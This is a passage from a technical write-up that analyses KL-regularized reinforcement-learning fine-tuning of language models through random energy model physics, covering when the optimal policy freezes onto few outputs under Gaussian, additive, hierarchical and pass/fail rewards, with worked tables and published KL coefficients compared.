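The drift also makes the frozen policy slightly less concentrated. In this example, the average participation ratio at half the critical temperature is 0.38 instead of 0.5. The leading output changes often as T falls. The surprisals of two top outputs typically differ by nearly 20 nats, so lowering T by 5 or 6 per cent changes their relative scores by about as much as the gap between those scores.

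### A worked example with 200 nats

Above T_c the predictions are the same as in the uniform model, with H in place of ln M. For H = 200 and s = 1:

| T | KL divergence (nats) | Mean reward | Entropy left (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 199.5 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 5 | 187.5 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 150 |
| 0.07 | 102 | 14.3 | 98 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 20 | 0 |

At T = 0.1 the policy's KL divergence has reached 50 nats, and it still uses about e^150, or 10^65, outputs. Halving the temperature again removes all of this variety. Two samples at T = 0.1 would practically never coincide, so a developer who looked for repeated outputs would see no warning. The KL divergence is a better guide. It is the sum of the token-level divergences along the output (Tang and Munos, 2025, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*), so the condition for freezing can also be stated per token.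 For a 500-token answer with 0.4 nats of entropy per token, freezing occurs when the KL divergence reaches 0.4 nats per token, compared with 0.1 at T = 0.1.

As in the uniform model, independent reward errors with a standard deviation of T_c usually change which output wins. Here T_c is 0.05, so the errors' variance is 0.25 per cent of the reward's, and two reward functions with a correlation of 0.9975 would usually produce different winners. Reward models fitted to different samples of human preferences are unlikely to agree nearly that closely.

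The example's weak point is its assumption of a Gaussian tail. The probability that a Gaussian variable is at least 20 standard deviations above its mean is about 3 in 10^89. With a million sampled outputs, we can estimate the distribution only up to about five standard deviations above the mean, which is enough to check the predictions down to T = 0.2. No reward model is known to be Gaussian at 10 standard deviations, let alone 20, and many have a maximum score well below that.

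A different tail can change T_c by a large factor. Replacing ln M by H in the results for the tails exp(−x^p) that Bouchaud and Mézard studied gives

T_c = 1 / (p · H^(1 − 1/p))

for p above 1, in units of the tail's own scale. With H = 200, this is 0.11 for p = 1.5 and 0.005 for p = 4. Both tails look unremarkable in a modest sample, yet their critical temperatures differ by a factor of more than 20.

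High-reward outputs would also be impractical to find if rewards were truly independent. Knowing about one output would not help predict another's reward, so training could find an output 20 standard deviations above the mean only by drawing it, which would take about 10^89 samples. A training run can get far beyond the best output it has sampled only if similar outputs earn similar rewards, which the random energy model rules out.

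### Longer outputs freeze at lower temperatures

Physicists keep T_c fixed by letting the variance of the energy grow in proportion to the number of spins. Merhav explains that they do this because, in a material where each spin interacts with a limited number of neighbours, the energy is a sum of independent terms, and the number of terms is proportional to the number of spins.

A reward score usually has no such growth. A reward model gives one number to a whole response, and a pass/fail checker gives 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5 whether the answer has 50 tokens or 5,000. The entropy H still grows roughly in proportion to length. If each token contributes h nats and the output has L tokens, then

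T_c = s / √(2hL)

so quadrupling the length halves the critical temperature. With s = 1 and h = 0.4, T_c is 0.071 for 250 tokens and 0.035 for 1,000. At a KL coefficient of 0.05, the model would be frozen on prompts that call for 250-token answers and would still have about 200 nats of entropy on prompts that call for 1,000-token answers. The formula thus predicts that, at a given coefficient, short answers lose their diversity first.

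Above T_c, the KL divergence is s²/(2T²), which doesn't depend on length. At the same KL coefficient, the distribution over longer answers therefore shifts less per token. It also has more entropy to lose before it freezes onto a few outputs.

Rewards that add up over tokens behave differently. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024), Yang, Salamatian and colleagues analyse a model that draws each token independently and a reward that is a sum of token scores. The spread of this reward grows as the square root of length, as in physics, but the Gibbs policy reweights each token separately. In their example, three tokens have reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and their scores are the logarithms of 2/3, 1/9 and 2/9. At T = 1 the probabilities become 0.48, 0.12 and 0.40. For 1,000-token outputs, the policy then has a KL divergence of about 220 nats from the reference model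 but still has more than 970 nats of entropy. It doesn't freeze at any positive temperature, because outputs that share most of their tokens have similar rewards. A large KL divergence alone is therefore not a sign of condensation. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the analysis to models in which each token depends on the one before.

### How the coefficients used in training compare

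Only the ratio of T to the reward's spread s matters, so a KL coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing the reward's scale. Song and Zhu make this explicit by dividing the coefficient by an overall reward scale. The standard form of GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of rewards among the sampled answers to the same prompt, which makes s about 1.

Published KL coefficients vary widely. Shah and colleagues used coefficients from 0.05 to 1 when training on mathematics problems, and 0.005 in asynchronous runs, where the model learns from samples from older versions of itself. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) used 0.001, as did *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) for a 32-billion-parameter model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) set the coefficient to zero in three runs. The last column below gives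 the Gaussian formula's values for s = 1 and 0.4 nats per token, at each run's maximum output length.

| Run | Maximum output (tokens) | KL coefficient | T_c from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, mathematics | 1,024 | 0.05 to 1 | 0.035 |
| Shah and colleagues, asynchronous | 4,096 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers* | 4,096 | 0.001 | 0.017 |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | 16,384 | 0 | 0.009 |
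| *DeepSeek-R1* | 32,768 | 0.001 | 0.006 |

Most answers are shorter than the maximum, which would raise T_c, while a reward spread below 1 would lower it. The entropy per token also differs between models, but halving it raises T_c by only 41 per cent. The coefficients of 0.001 fall below T_c under almost any of these adjustments. For T = 0.001 and s = 0.5, the formula for the unfrozen phase gives a KL divergence of 125,000 nats, several times the entropy of the longest outputs in the table.

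This does not mean that these models condensed. Runs of this kind often use pass/fail rewards, for which the Gaussian formula is badly wrong. When half of the outputs pass, the best possible reward is one standard deviation above the mean, not 20. A simple bound shows the effect. The optimal policy scores at least as well on the objective as the reference model does, so T times the KL divergence cannot exceed the gain in reward. For rewards between 0 and 1,

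KL ≤ 1/T

which is 1,000 nats at T = 0.001 and 10 nats at T = 0.1. The optimum for a pass/fail reward can be much closer than this, because all the accepted outputs tie and the policy has no reason to choose among them.

Papers report the KL distance less often than the coefficient. Shah and colleagues plot the distance without giving values in the text, as do Tang and Munos. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with a coefficient of 0.001. They describe the result as a low-KL regime, in which the policy stays close enough to the reference model that KL(p ‖ q) and KL(q ‖ p) are about equal. A frozen policy would be far outside this regime.

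Several results suggest that a coefficient this small has little influence on where training ends. *iGRPO* (2026) compared values from 0 to 0.001, found small differences in accuracy, and settled on 0. In *AGPO* (2026), reducing the coefficient from 0.001 to 0 raised single-attempt accuracy by less than two percentage points on each of five mathematics benchmarks. If the penalty were limiting how far the policy moves, removing it should have a larger effect. Training probably ends for other reasons, such as a fixed number of steps or a reward close to its maximum.

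Replacing the reference model during training complicates the comparison further. The DeepSeek run did this every 400 steps. If each round between replacements reaches its optimum, m rounds have the same effect as dividing T by m. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested this equivalence by keeping the original reference model and dividing the KL coefficient by the round number. This worked better than a fixed coefficient but worse than replacing the reference model. The two methods have the same optimum in theory, so at least one must have stopped short of it. The number of samples in the DeepSeek run also suggests that training stops short of the optimum. At 512 outputs per step, the run drew about 205,000 outputs between replacements, spread over many questions. If rewards were independent, the best of 205,000 draws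 would be less than five standard deviations above the mean.

The coefficient may not even act as a temperature. Tang and Munos show that when developers put the common low-variance estimate of the KL divergence directly into the loss, as GRPO does, the gradient belongs to the reversed divergence, KL(q ‖ p). For a single choice among many options, the optimum is then

p(y) = T · q(y) / (λ − r(y))

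where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is not a Boltzmann distribution, and it condenses much more readily. In the 200-nat example the best reward is at least 20, so λ is too, and ordinary outputs with rewards near 0 have a combined share of at most about T/20. At T = 0.1, the best output would have more than 99 per cent of the probability, whereas the Gibbs policy would still use e^150 outputs. The reversed divergence penalizes a policy for neglecting the reference model's usual outputs, and charges almost nothing for adding one extremely rare output.

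GRPO applies the estimate to whole sequences token by token, and Tang and Munos find that the result is not the gradient of any sequence-level divergence. The estimate made little difference in their Llama run, where the policy stayed close to the reference model. A test of the predicted T_c would need a penalty with the correct gradient, such as the log-ratio subtracted from the reward, which Shah and colleagues recommend. It would also need a reward with a long upper tail and training that continues until the policy stops changing.

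## What changes when similar outputs score alike, or many outputs tie?

In the random energy model (REM), outputs have independent rewards and no two rewards are equal. Language model rewards break both assumptions. Two answers that differ by one word usually score almost the same, and a pass/fail checker gives every accepted answer the same score. Either change can leave the Gibbs policy spread over very many outputs at temperatures where the REM would be frozen. Correlated rewards can also make the policy settle on a broad type of answer at a higher temperature than the REM predicts, while the wording still varies.

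### Rewards that add up over tokens

Suppose an output has 100 tokens, and the reference model samples each one from two equally likely options. One option adds 0.1 to the reward and the other subtracts 0.1. There are M = 2^100 outputs, so ln M is 69.3, and the reward has a standard deviation of 1. A REM with the same number of outputs and the same variance freezes at T = 0.085.

The additive reward instead behaves like the earlier example of coin flips, which never freeze above T = 0. The Gibbs policy chooses every token independently and picks the better option with probability

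1 / (1 + exp(−0.2/T))

| T | Entropy in the REM (nats) | Entropy with additive rewards (nats) | Probability of the best output, additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56.8 | 58.2 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.085 | 0 | 29.5 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.51 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.995 |

At T = 0.085, an entropy of 29.5 nats corresponds to more than 10^12 outputs. The participation ratio gives a lower count, about 30 million, but the policy is far from frozen by either measure. As the temperature falls further, the best output eventually dominates, and its probability passes 50 per cent at T = 0.04. With L tokens of the same kind, it passes 50 per cent at a temperature of about 0.2/ln(1.44L), which falls slowly as L grows.

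These 10^12 outputs are fairly similar. Each token is the better option 91 per cent of the time, so two draws agree on about 84 of their 100 tokens. Outputs that differ from the best one in a single token score only 0.2 less, whereas in the REM outputs near the best one are unlikely to score well.

With a uniform reference model, however, the correlations affect condensation only through the list of rewards. Randomly shuffling the additive rewards among the 2^100 outputs would stop similar outputs from scoring alike, but the entropy at T = 0.085 would still be 29.5 nats. The REM fails here because it draws its rewards from a Gaussian instead. The best of those would be near 11.8, while 100 tokens contributing 0.1 each can't add up to more than 10.

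When the reference model is not uniform, condensation depends on how rewards are assigned to outputs, even if the overall distribution of rewards stays the same. In the three-token example of Yang and colleagues, the reference entropy is 1,030 nats for 1,000 tokens. If every output drew an independent reward from that overall distribution, the policy would freeze when its KL divergence reached 1,030 nats, at T ≈ 0.39. The additive policy has the same KL divergence at that temperature but keeps 455 nats of entropy. A policy's KL divergence and entropy add up to the average surprisal of its outputs under the reference model. With additive rewards, the high-scoring outputs contain many copies of the token that is rarest under the reference model, so their average surprisal is 1,485 nats, which is above the reference entropy.

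### Best-of-n with additive rewards

Yang and colleagues also compare the Gibbs policy with best-of-n, again for independent tokens and additive rewards. If the Gibbs policy has a KL divergence of D nats and n = exp(D), then as outputs get longer, the KL divergence between the two distributions divided by output length goes to zero.

Unlike the Gibbs policy, best-of-n does not choose the tokens independently. In one of their examples, the reference model writes two tokens, the best token has probability 0.2, and n is 2. Best-of-n picks the best token 33 per cent of the time in each position, but it picks it in both positions only 7.8 per cent of the time, compared with 11.2 per cent if the choices were independent. An output with one good token is often selected, so selection favours a good token less strongly in the other position. For long outputs, however, the proportions of each token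 are almost the same under both methods.

Long outputs require far more samples than anyone could draw. At T = 1, the three-token example needs about e^220 samples for an output of 1,000 tokens. The theorem also concerns the average divergence per token, so the total divergence can grow, provided it grows more slowly than the length.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, drop both assumptions and derive a formula that holds for any reward:

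gain in mean reward = T · [KL(g ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ g)]

It follows from writing ln(g/q) as r/T − ln Z and subtracting its average under q from its average under g. They then estimate the best reward for each KL divergence on a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-n comes close to this limit, while PPO and GRPO fall well short. The comparison is less informative at large KL divergences, because the limit is estimated from a finite pool of reference samples, weighted as in soft best-of-n. With n samples, the estimated KL divergence can't exceed ln n, and near that value the estimate depends on the same few top samples that best-of-n would choose.

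### Scores that depend on context

Real models generate each token based on earlier ones. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extends the results to a reference model that is a Markov chain, in which each token depends only on the one before, and to rewards that are sums of scores for adjacent pairs of tokens. The results also cover models in which each token depends on several previous ones, if each state of the chain is a short block of text.

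The Gibbs policy is then still a Markov chain. If the reference model moves from a to b with probability P(a,b) and this step scores r(a,b), the new probability of the step is

P(a,b) · exp(r(a,b)/T) · h(b) / h(a)

Here h(b) is the average of exp(future reward/T) over the reference model's continuations from b, and h(a) is the same average one step earlier. The factor h(b)/h(a) adjusts a token's probability for the rewards that could follow it. Near the end of the output, h depends on how many tokens remain, but elsewhere the probabilities settle to constant values. At any positive temperature, the policy can take every step the reference model can, so its entropy still grows in proportion to length and it does not freeze.

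For such systems, the numbers P(a,b) exp(r(a,b)/T) form a table called a transfer matrix. For long chains, ln Z is the length times the logarithm of the matrix's largest eigenvalue. If the matrix has a fixed finite size, every state can reach every other, and the entries depend smoothly on T (strictly, analytically), then the eigenvalue does too, and no phase transition is possible above T = 0. Cuesta and Sánchez prove a broad version of this theorem in *General non-existence theorem for phase transitions in one-dimensional systems*. They also collect one-dimensional models with short-range interactions that do have transitions because the models violate one of the theorem's conditions.

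The change can still be abrupt in practice. *Spectral mechanism and nearly reducible transfer matrices for pseudotransitions in one-dimensional systems* (2025) analyses transfer matrices in which two groups of states are almost cut off from each other. A language model that rarely switches between two styles mid-answer would have such a matrix. As T falls, its policy could shift from one style to the other over a very narrow temperature range, although every quantity remains smooth.

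These results require the context to stay short as the output gets longer. If a token's score can depend on everything before it, any reward function can be written as a sum of token scores by giving every token a score of zero except the last, which gets the reward of the whole output. The REM can be written this way too. Modern language models and reward models use the whole context, so the theorem does not rule out freezing for them. The additive examples don't freeze because a given choice is worth the same, or nearly the same, in a vast number of outputs.

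### Freezing one level at a time

The generalized random energy model lies between fully shared token scores and fully independent rewards. In *A generalization of the Random Energy Model which includes correlations between energies*, Derrida (1985) arranged the states in nested groups that form a tree. Each branch has an independent Gaussian score, and a state's energy is the sum of the scores along the path to it. Two states in the same subgroup therefore tend to have more similar energies than two that share only a larger group.

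Take a tree with two levels. In a language model, the first might be the plan of an answer and the second its wording. Suppose there are e^G₁ plans, each with e^G₂ wordings, and the scores have standard deviations s₁ for plans and s₂ for wordings. Each level has its own REM temperature:

T₁ = s₁/√(2G₁) and T₂ = s₂/√(2G₂)

If T₁ is higher than T₂, the model has two transitions. At T₁ the weight collapses onto a few plans, but within each plan the wording behaves as it would at high temperature until it freezes at T₂.

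As an example, divide the 200 nats of the previous section into 20 nats of plan (about 485 million plans) and 180 nats of wording. Let each level account for half of a total reward variance of 1. Then T₁ is 0.112 and T₂ is 0.037, compared with a critical temperature of 0.05 if all the rewards were independent. To leading order:

| T | Entropy of the plan (nats) | Entropy of the wording (nats) | Chance that two draws share a plan | Chance that two draws are identical |
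|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.75 | 173.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 155 | 11% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 80 | 55% | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 73% | 20% |

At T = 0.05, two sampled outputs follow the same plan more than half the time, but the policy has about e^80 wordings for each plan, so in practice no output would ever repeat. Detecting this condensation requires sorting sampled outputs by plan and computing the participation ratio of the plans.

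The plan also freezes at a small KL divergence. At T₁ the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 40 nats, 20 from the plan and 20 from the wording. This total is a fifth of the reference entropy, so comparing the two would not show that nearly all the plans had disappeared from the policy's outputs.

The probabilities in the table come from *Much ado about Derrida's GREM* (Bovier and Kurkova, 2004). Bovier and Kurkova prove that once the first level has frozen, two draws share a first-level group with average probability 1 − T/T₁. They also prove that, between the two transitions, the smallest sets with a finite share of the weight are whole groups. In their model, the states in a group have the same first spins. The equivalent for text would be a group of outputs that begin the same way but whose continuations still vary.

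If T₁ is lower than T₂, there is only one transition, at the REM temperature for the total variance and total entropy. Derrida explains that the differences between groups are then too small to freeze the groups separately. The wording can't freeze first, because every plan has its own set of wordings, and as long as the policy is spread over many plans it is also spread over many outputs. So plans freeze early when

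s₁²/G₁ > s₂²/G₂

or in other words, when the plan's share of the reward variance is larger than its share of the entropy. In the example, the plan has 10 per cent of the entropy, so it freezes separately if it accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance. Many rewards for language models plausibly meet this condition, since the choice of method usually matters more to the correctness of a proof than the choice of words, although it takes up far fewer nats. The variance shares could be estimated by fixing a plan, sampling several answers that follow it, and comparing the variation within plans with the variation between them.

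With more levels, Bovier and Kurkova merge neighbouring levels until the ratio of variance to entropy falls from each merged level to the next. Each merged level then freezes at its own temperature, starting with the coarsest. Derrida notes that a model with infinitely many levels can have a continuous range of transition temperatures. *Multifractality and Freezing Phenomena in Random Energy Landscapes* (2009) describes this case for a particle in a random landscape. Freezing begins at T_c on the largest scale and spreads to smaller scales as the temperature falls.

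The hierarchy also matters when estimating T_c. If the rewards of all outputs for a prompt are shifted by the same random amount, perhaps because the prompt is easy, the shift cancels from the Gibbs policy. But measuring the spread of rewards across prompts would count the shift as part of s and overestimate T_c. *Glass transition of a particle in a random potential* makes the same point about physical systems, where a random shift common to all states changes the REM estimate of the transition temperature but not the true one.

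### Correlations that leave the critical temperature unchanged

At the boundary between one transition and several, every level has the same ratio of variance to entropy. This is the case for the earlier outputs of 100 binary tokens if each token's contribution to the reward is an independent Gaussian number, with a standard deviation of 0.1, for every possible text up to and including that token. The total variance is again 1. Two outputs that share their first 50 tokens have rewards with a correlation of 0.5, and two that differ only in the last token have a correlation of 0.99. Despite these strong correlations, the critical temperature is 0.085, the same as in the REM.

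In both this model and the first example, the reward is a sum of 100 token contributions. Token scores in the first example were the same in every context, but here they are drawn afresh for each preceding text. Knowing a good last token after one text therefore doesn't help predict the best last token after another.

The same thing happens without an exact tree. *Poisson–Dirichlet statistics for the extremes of a log-correlated Gaussian field* (Arguin and Zindy, 2014) places N points evenly around a circle and gives them Gaussian energies whose correlation falls with the logarithm of the distance. Among a million points, two that are a thousandth of the circle apart have a correlation of about one half. To leading order, the free energy is the same as for N independent energies, so the system freezes at the same temperature. *Poisson-Dirichlet statistics for the extremes of the two-dimensional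 discrete Gaussian free field* (Arguin and Zindy, 2015) proves the same for a random surface over a square grid.

In these systems, two draws below T_c are almost always either close neighbours or nearly unrelated, and they are neighbours with average probability 1 − T/T_c. Neighbours have almost equal energies, so they share the weight. Arguin and Zindy therefore find that the Poisson–Dirichlet distribution describes the shares of whole clusters, rather than of single states as in the REM. They compare this with branching Brownian motion, a tree-like process for which Bernard Derrida and Herbert Spohn had found the same pattern. For the 100-token tree at half its critical temperature, about half of all pairs of sampled outputs would diverge near the beginning, and the other half would agree until close to the end.

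Logarithmic correlations are the borderline case. If the large-scale differences have more variance than the small-scale ones, the freezing splits into separate transitions, as in Derrida's two-level model. If they have less, the critical temperature is that of independent energies with the same total variance. *Derrida's random energy models* (2014) explains that many correlated systems resemble the REM because their correlations are strong enough to require analysis at many scales, but too weak to make those scales behave differently. The review *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (2019) lists several exactly solved examples and a conjectured link to the largest values of the Riemann zeta function.

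Correlation alone therefore does not determine whether a policy freezes. Two-level, logarithmic and additive rewards all give similar outputs similar scores, but the plan freezes early with a two-level reward, the policy freezes at the REM temperature with a logarithmic reward, and nothing freezes with an additive reward. No one has measured which of these a real reward model most resembles. This probably varies with the reward, since a penalty on each long word is nearly additive, whereas a judgement of whether an argument works depends on the whole text.

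### Tied outputs keep their reference odds

Ties correspond to s₂ = 0 in the two-level model, where all members of a group have the same reward. Then T₂ is zero, so the choice within the group never freezes. This result is exact because temperature affects the odds between two outputs only through the difference in their rewards, so tied outputs keep their reference odds at every temperature.

For a pass/fail reward, which is 1 for accepted outputs and 0 for the rest, this determines the whole policy. Let a be the probability that an output of the reference model passes. The Gibbs policy's pass rate is

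μ = a / [a + (1 − a) exp(−1/T)]

The policy's accepted outputs follow the filtered model, which is the reference model conditioned on passing, and its rejected outputs follow the reference model conditioned on failing. Temperature changes only the proportions of the two. As T goes to zero, μ goes to 1 and the policy approaches the filtered model.

The filtered model can be very diverse. If the reference model has 200 nats of entropy and one output in 100 passes, regardless of surprisal, the filtered model has about 195 nats. A REM with the same reward variance would freeze at T = 0.005. The Gibbs policy has no transition at that temperature, where it produces a failing output with probability about 10^−85.

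Filtering does not add diversity, though. If one answer has 90 per cent of the reference model's probability on accepted answers, the filtered model outputs it 90 per cent of the time. If the checker accepts only one short string, the model outputs only that string in the low-temperature limit.

### Dymetman's limit theorem

Dymetman states precisely in what sense the Gibbs policy g approaches the filtered model f as T goes to zero:

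- The probability of each output converges to its probability under f.
- The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outputs, goes to zero.
- KL(f ‖ g) goes to zero.
- KL(g ‖ f) is infinite at every T above zero.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* credits the first two parts to earlier work on the filtered model. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) describes this model as enforcing correctness while keeping the variety of valid answers. The third part appears to be new.

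All four follow from the formula for the pass rate. On accepted outputs, g is μ times f, so KL(f ‖ g) = −ln μ and the total variation distance is 1 − μ. Both approach 0 as μ approaches 1. The reverse divergence, KL(g ‖ f), is infinite because g gives rejected outputs a small positive probability while f gives them none, which makes the ratio g/f infinite there.

Two distributions can behave almost identically even when the KL divergence between them is infinite. With a = 0.5 and T = 0.05, only about one output in 500 million fails, so no practical test on samples would distinguish g from f. The infinity does matter for training, because a language model p with a softmax output gives every string some probability. KL(p ‖ f) is therefore infinite however good the model is, and a developer can't train the model by minimizing it. The reverse, KL(f ‖ p), is usually finite and can serve as an objective.

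The filtered model is also the closest to the reference model of all distributions that always pass. For any such distribution p,

KL(p ‖ q) = KL(p ‖ f) − ln a

and the first term on the right is zero only for p = f. The Gibbs policy's KL divergence therefore stays below −ln a at every temperature. With a pass rate of one in 100, this limit is 4.6 nats, even at the coefficient of 0.001 for which the general bound, 1/T, allows 1,000.

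### Five outputs

Dymetman illustrates the limit with five outputs, whose reference probabilities are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The first three pass. They have half of the probability in total, so the filtered model doubles each of them:

| Distribution | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gibbs policy, T = 1 | 0.146 | 0.322 | 0.263 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
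| Gibbs policy, T = 0.25 | 0.196 | 0.432 | 0.354 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Filtered model | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |

Output 2 is 2.2 times as probable as output 1 in every row. The effective number of outputs, 1/Y, falls from 4.6 to 2.75 and stops there.

The example also compares the filtered model with three other policies. One always gives output 1. A near copy of the filtered model passes 93 per cent of the time, with a total variation distance of only 0.07 from the filtered model. A lopsided policy gives output 3 with probability 0.88 and passes 98 per cent of the time, but its distance is 0.54. Their values of the KL-regularized objective are:

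| Policy | Pass rate | KL from the reference model (nats) | Objective at T = 0.1 | Objective at T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 100% | 0.69 | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| Near copy | 93% | 0.44 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Lopsided | 98% | 1.22 | 0.858 | 0.968 |
| Always output 1 | 100% | 2.30 | 0.770 | 0.977 |

The filtered model is the best of the four at both temperatures, but the order of the other three reverses. The lopsided policy beats the near copy below T ≈ 0.064, and always giving output 1 beats both below T ≈ 0.018. At low temperature, a slightly higher pass rate outweighs any loss of variety. The order of the other three doesn't matter if training can reach the filtered model, but Dymetman argues that a model unable to represent it may concentrate on a few accepted outputs instead.

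The filtered model's advantage also shrinks as T falls. Always giving output 1 scores 0.16 lower than the filtered model at T = 0.1 and 0.016 lower at T = 0.01. At T = 0 every policy that always passes scores exactly 1, whether it uses one output or all the accepted ones. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from this tie and changes the objective to restore diversity.

### When accepted outputs are rare

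Solving the formula for the pass rate gives the temperature at which the Gibbs policy reaches a chosen value of μ:

1/T = ln[μ/(1 − μ)] + ln[(1 − a)/a]

Dymetman points out that the temperature needed to reach a given pass rate depends heavily on the reference model. A pass rate of 90 per cent requires T = 0.23 if the reference model passes 10 per cent of the time, and about 0.45 if it passes half the time. If it already passes 90 per cent of the time, no reward is needed and T is infinite. The same value of T therefore has different effects on different models, and on easy and hard prompts within one run.

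When a is very small, the policy switches sharply from failing to passing as T falls. If a is e^−50, the pass rate rises from 10 to 90 per cent as T falls from 0.0209 to 0.0192, reaching one half at T = 0.02. The weight shifts abruptly from ordinary outputs to extremely rare ones, as it does for rewards with tails heavier than exponential. With heavy tails, a few outputs then hold a finite share of the weight, but here the weight is spread over all the accepted outputs. There are about e^150 of them if the reference model has 200 nats of entropy and acceptance is unrelated to surprisal. So an abrupt change in a policy's behaviour at some KL coefficient is not enough to establish that the policy has condensed onto a few outputs.

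### Near-ties

A tie preserves diversity only if it is exact, or if the remaining differences are small compared with the temperature. Developers may add minor terms to a pass/fail reward, such as a penalty for length or a bonus for formatting, and accepted outputs then differ in reward only through these terms. If the terms behave like independent Gaussian rewards with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the filtered model has 195 nats of entropy, the Gaussian formula gives a critical temperature of 0.001 for the accepted outputs. Several published runs use that value as their coefficient, so a secondary term with a spread of only 2 per cent of the main reward could be enough to condense the optimal policy. A length penalty is closer to an additive reward than to an independent one, so it would shift the policy towards shorter answers without freezing their wording. A score from a second language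 model, added to separate good solutions from adequate ones, would be more likely to produce condensation.

Rounding scores creates ties. If a judge gives whole-number marks from 1 to 10, outputs with the same mark keep their relative odds under the reference model. As the temperature falls toward zero, the policy approaches the reference model conditioned on the highest mark that any output gets. Its diversity then depends on how many outputs get that mark and on their reference probabilities. If the judge instead reports scores to many decimal places, the ties disappear, and at low enough temperature the policy concentrates on whichever output happens to have the highest score.

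## Do trained language models follow the predicted distribution?

Trained language models approximately follow the predicted distribution in small tasks. In the most direct test, a model's choices shifted in the pattern the Gibbs formula predicts, but only about a third as far as the KL coefficient implied. That test had at most seven options per prompt, which is too few for a freezing transition. Models often lose diversity in larger training runs, but much of this loss has features that the Gibbs policy can't have. Nobody has yet shown condensation in a trained language model.

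### A test with a handful of choices

Song and Zhu trained Qwen3.5-9B to choose the next step in a plan. In one task, the steps are eight safety tests for an office assistant, and the model can move from any test to any other. In the second task, the steps are 12 checkpoints in a heat-conduction problem, arranged in a ring, with four allowed moves from each. The reward for a move depends only on its destination. The prompt lists the options without their rewards.

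Song and Zhu could measure the probability of every option because there were so few. They drew 4,096 answers from each starting point after each round of training. Many strings can name the same destination, but they all earn the same reward, so the Gibbs policy keeps them in the same proportions as in the reference distribution. The formula therefore applies directly to destinations.

Training ran for eight rounds of four steps each, with a KL coefficient of 0.375. At the start of each round, the reference model was reset to the current model. The final nominal temperature was therefore 0.375/8, or about 0.047, assuming that every round reached its optimum.

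To find the actual temperature, Song and Zhu used a relation between any two Gibbs policies with the same rewards and reference model:

(1/T₂ − 1/T₁) · (R₂ − R₁) = KL(p₂ ‖ p₁) + KL(p₁ ‖ p₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the mean rewards. The rewards and divergences are measurable, so the relation gives the change in 1/T. The fitted temperatures were 3.04 times the nominal ones for the safety tests and 3.45 times for the physics task, which puts the final values at about 0.14 and 0.16.

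With this one fitted number per task, the formula predicts how much each choice's probability changes from its initial value. Over all eight rounds, the predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.76 for the safety tests and 0.89 for the physics task, so the formula accounts for roughly 58 and 79 per cent of the variation, respectively.

The factor of three seems to come from too little training. Song and Zhu repeated the safety task with eight KL coefficients between 0.2 and 5, and the factor was close to 1 for coefficients of 1.5 and above. A stronger penalty moves the optimum closer to the starting model, so the same number of steps is enough to reach it. The factor also came close to 1 at the original coefficient of 0.375 when they increased the product of the learning rate and the number of steps per round eightfold. A language model can therefore reach the Gibbs policy when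 it has few options and enough training.

### A reward gap is not a freezing transition

At low temperature, Song and Zhu's formulas for the mean reward and entropy are

mean reward ≈ best reward − A exp(−Δ/T)

entropy ≈ H₀ + (A/T) exp(−Δ/T)

Here Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards, H₀ is the entropy left among destinations tied for best, and A is Δ times the reference odds of the second-best destinations against the best ones. The policy concentrates when T falls well below Δ. Any system with a few options does this, and the temperature at which it happens depends on the rewards the designer chose.

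In the random energy model (REM), the critical temperature T_c depends on the number of states and the spread of their rewards. A distribution over seven options has at most 1.95 nats of entropy. For seven states, the REM's formula gives a transition width of about half of T_c, so there is no distinct transition to observe. One trained checkpoint in the safety task had an entropy of 0.98 nats, equivalent to about 2.7 equally likely choices.

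The chance that two draws differ also falls at different rates as T approaches zero. With a known gap, it falls exponentially in 1/T. In the REM, its average over sets of rewards is T/T_c, which falls only linearly with T, because in some sets the top two rewards are nearly tied. Seeing this difference would require many reward functions, but the main experiment used one per task.

Song and Zhu varied the rewards by adding terms that depended on the starting point as well as the destination. Mean reward still rose during training, but with the larger terms, entropy no longer fell. A rising reward alone therefore does not show that a policy is concentrating.

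### Does the objective itself ask for collapse?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the KL-regularized objective itself specifies a loss of diversity, whichever algorithm optimizes it. They infer this from the odds formula. When the KL coefficient is small, an answer with slightly higher reward is far more likely than the alternatives, and among answers with equal reward, one that was rare before training stays rare.

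For unequal rewards, this is the same mechanism that causes condensation, applied to one pair of outputs at a time. It shows that one answer gets more weight than another, but not how many outputs share the weight among e^200 possible outputs. For equal rewards, the objective leaves the reference model's concentration unchanged.

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards of good outputs. It picks one output z as an anchor, usually the good output with the highest reference probability in the batch. Every output y whose reward is above a threshold then gets the reward

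r(z) + T · [ln q(z) − ln q(y)]

The second term adds reward for each output's extra surprisal. Substituting the total reward into the Gibbs formula cancels q(y), so all outputs above the threshold have the same probability.

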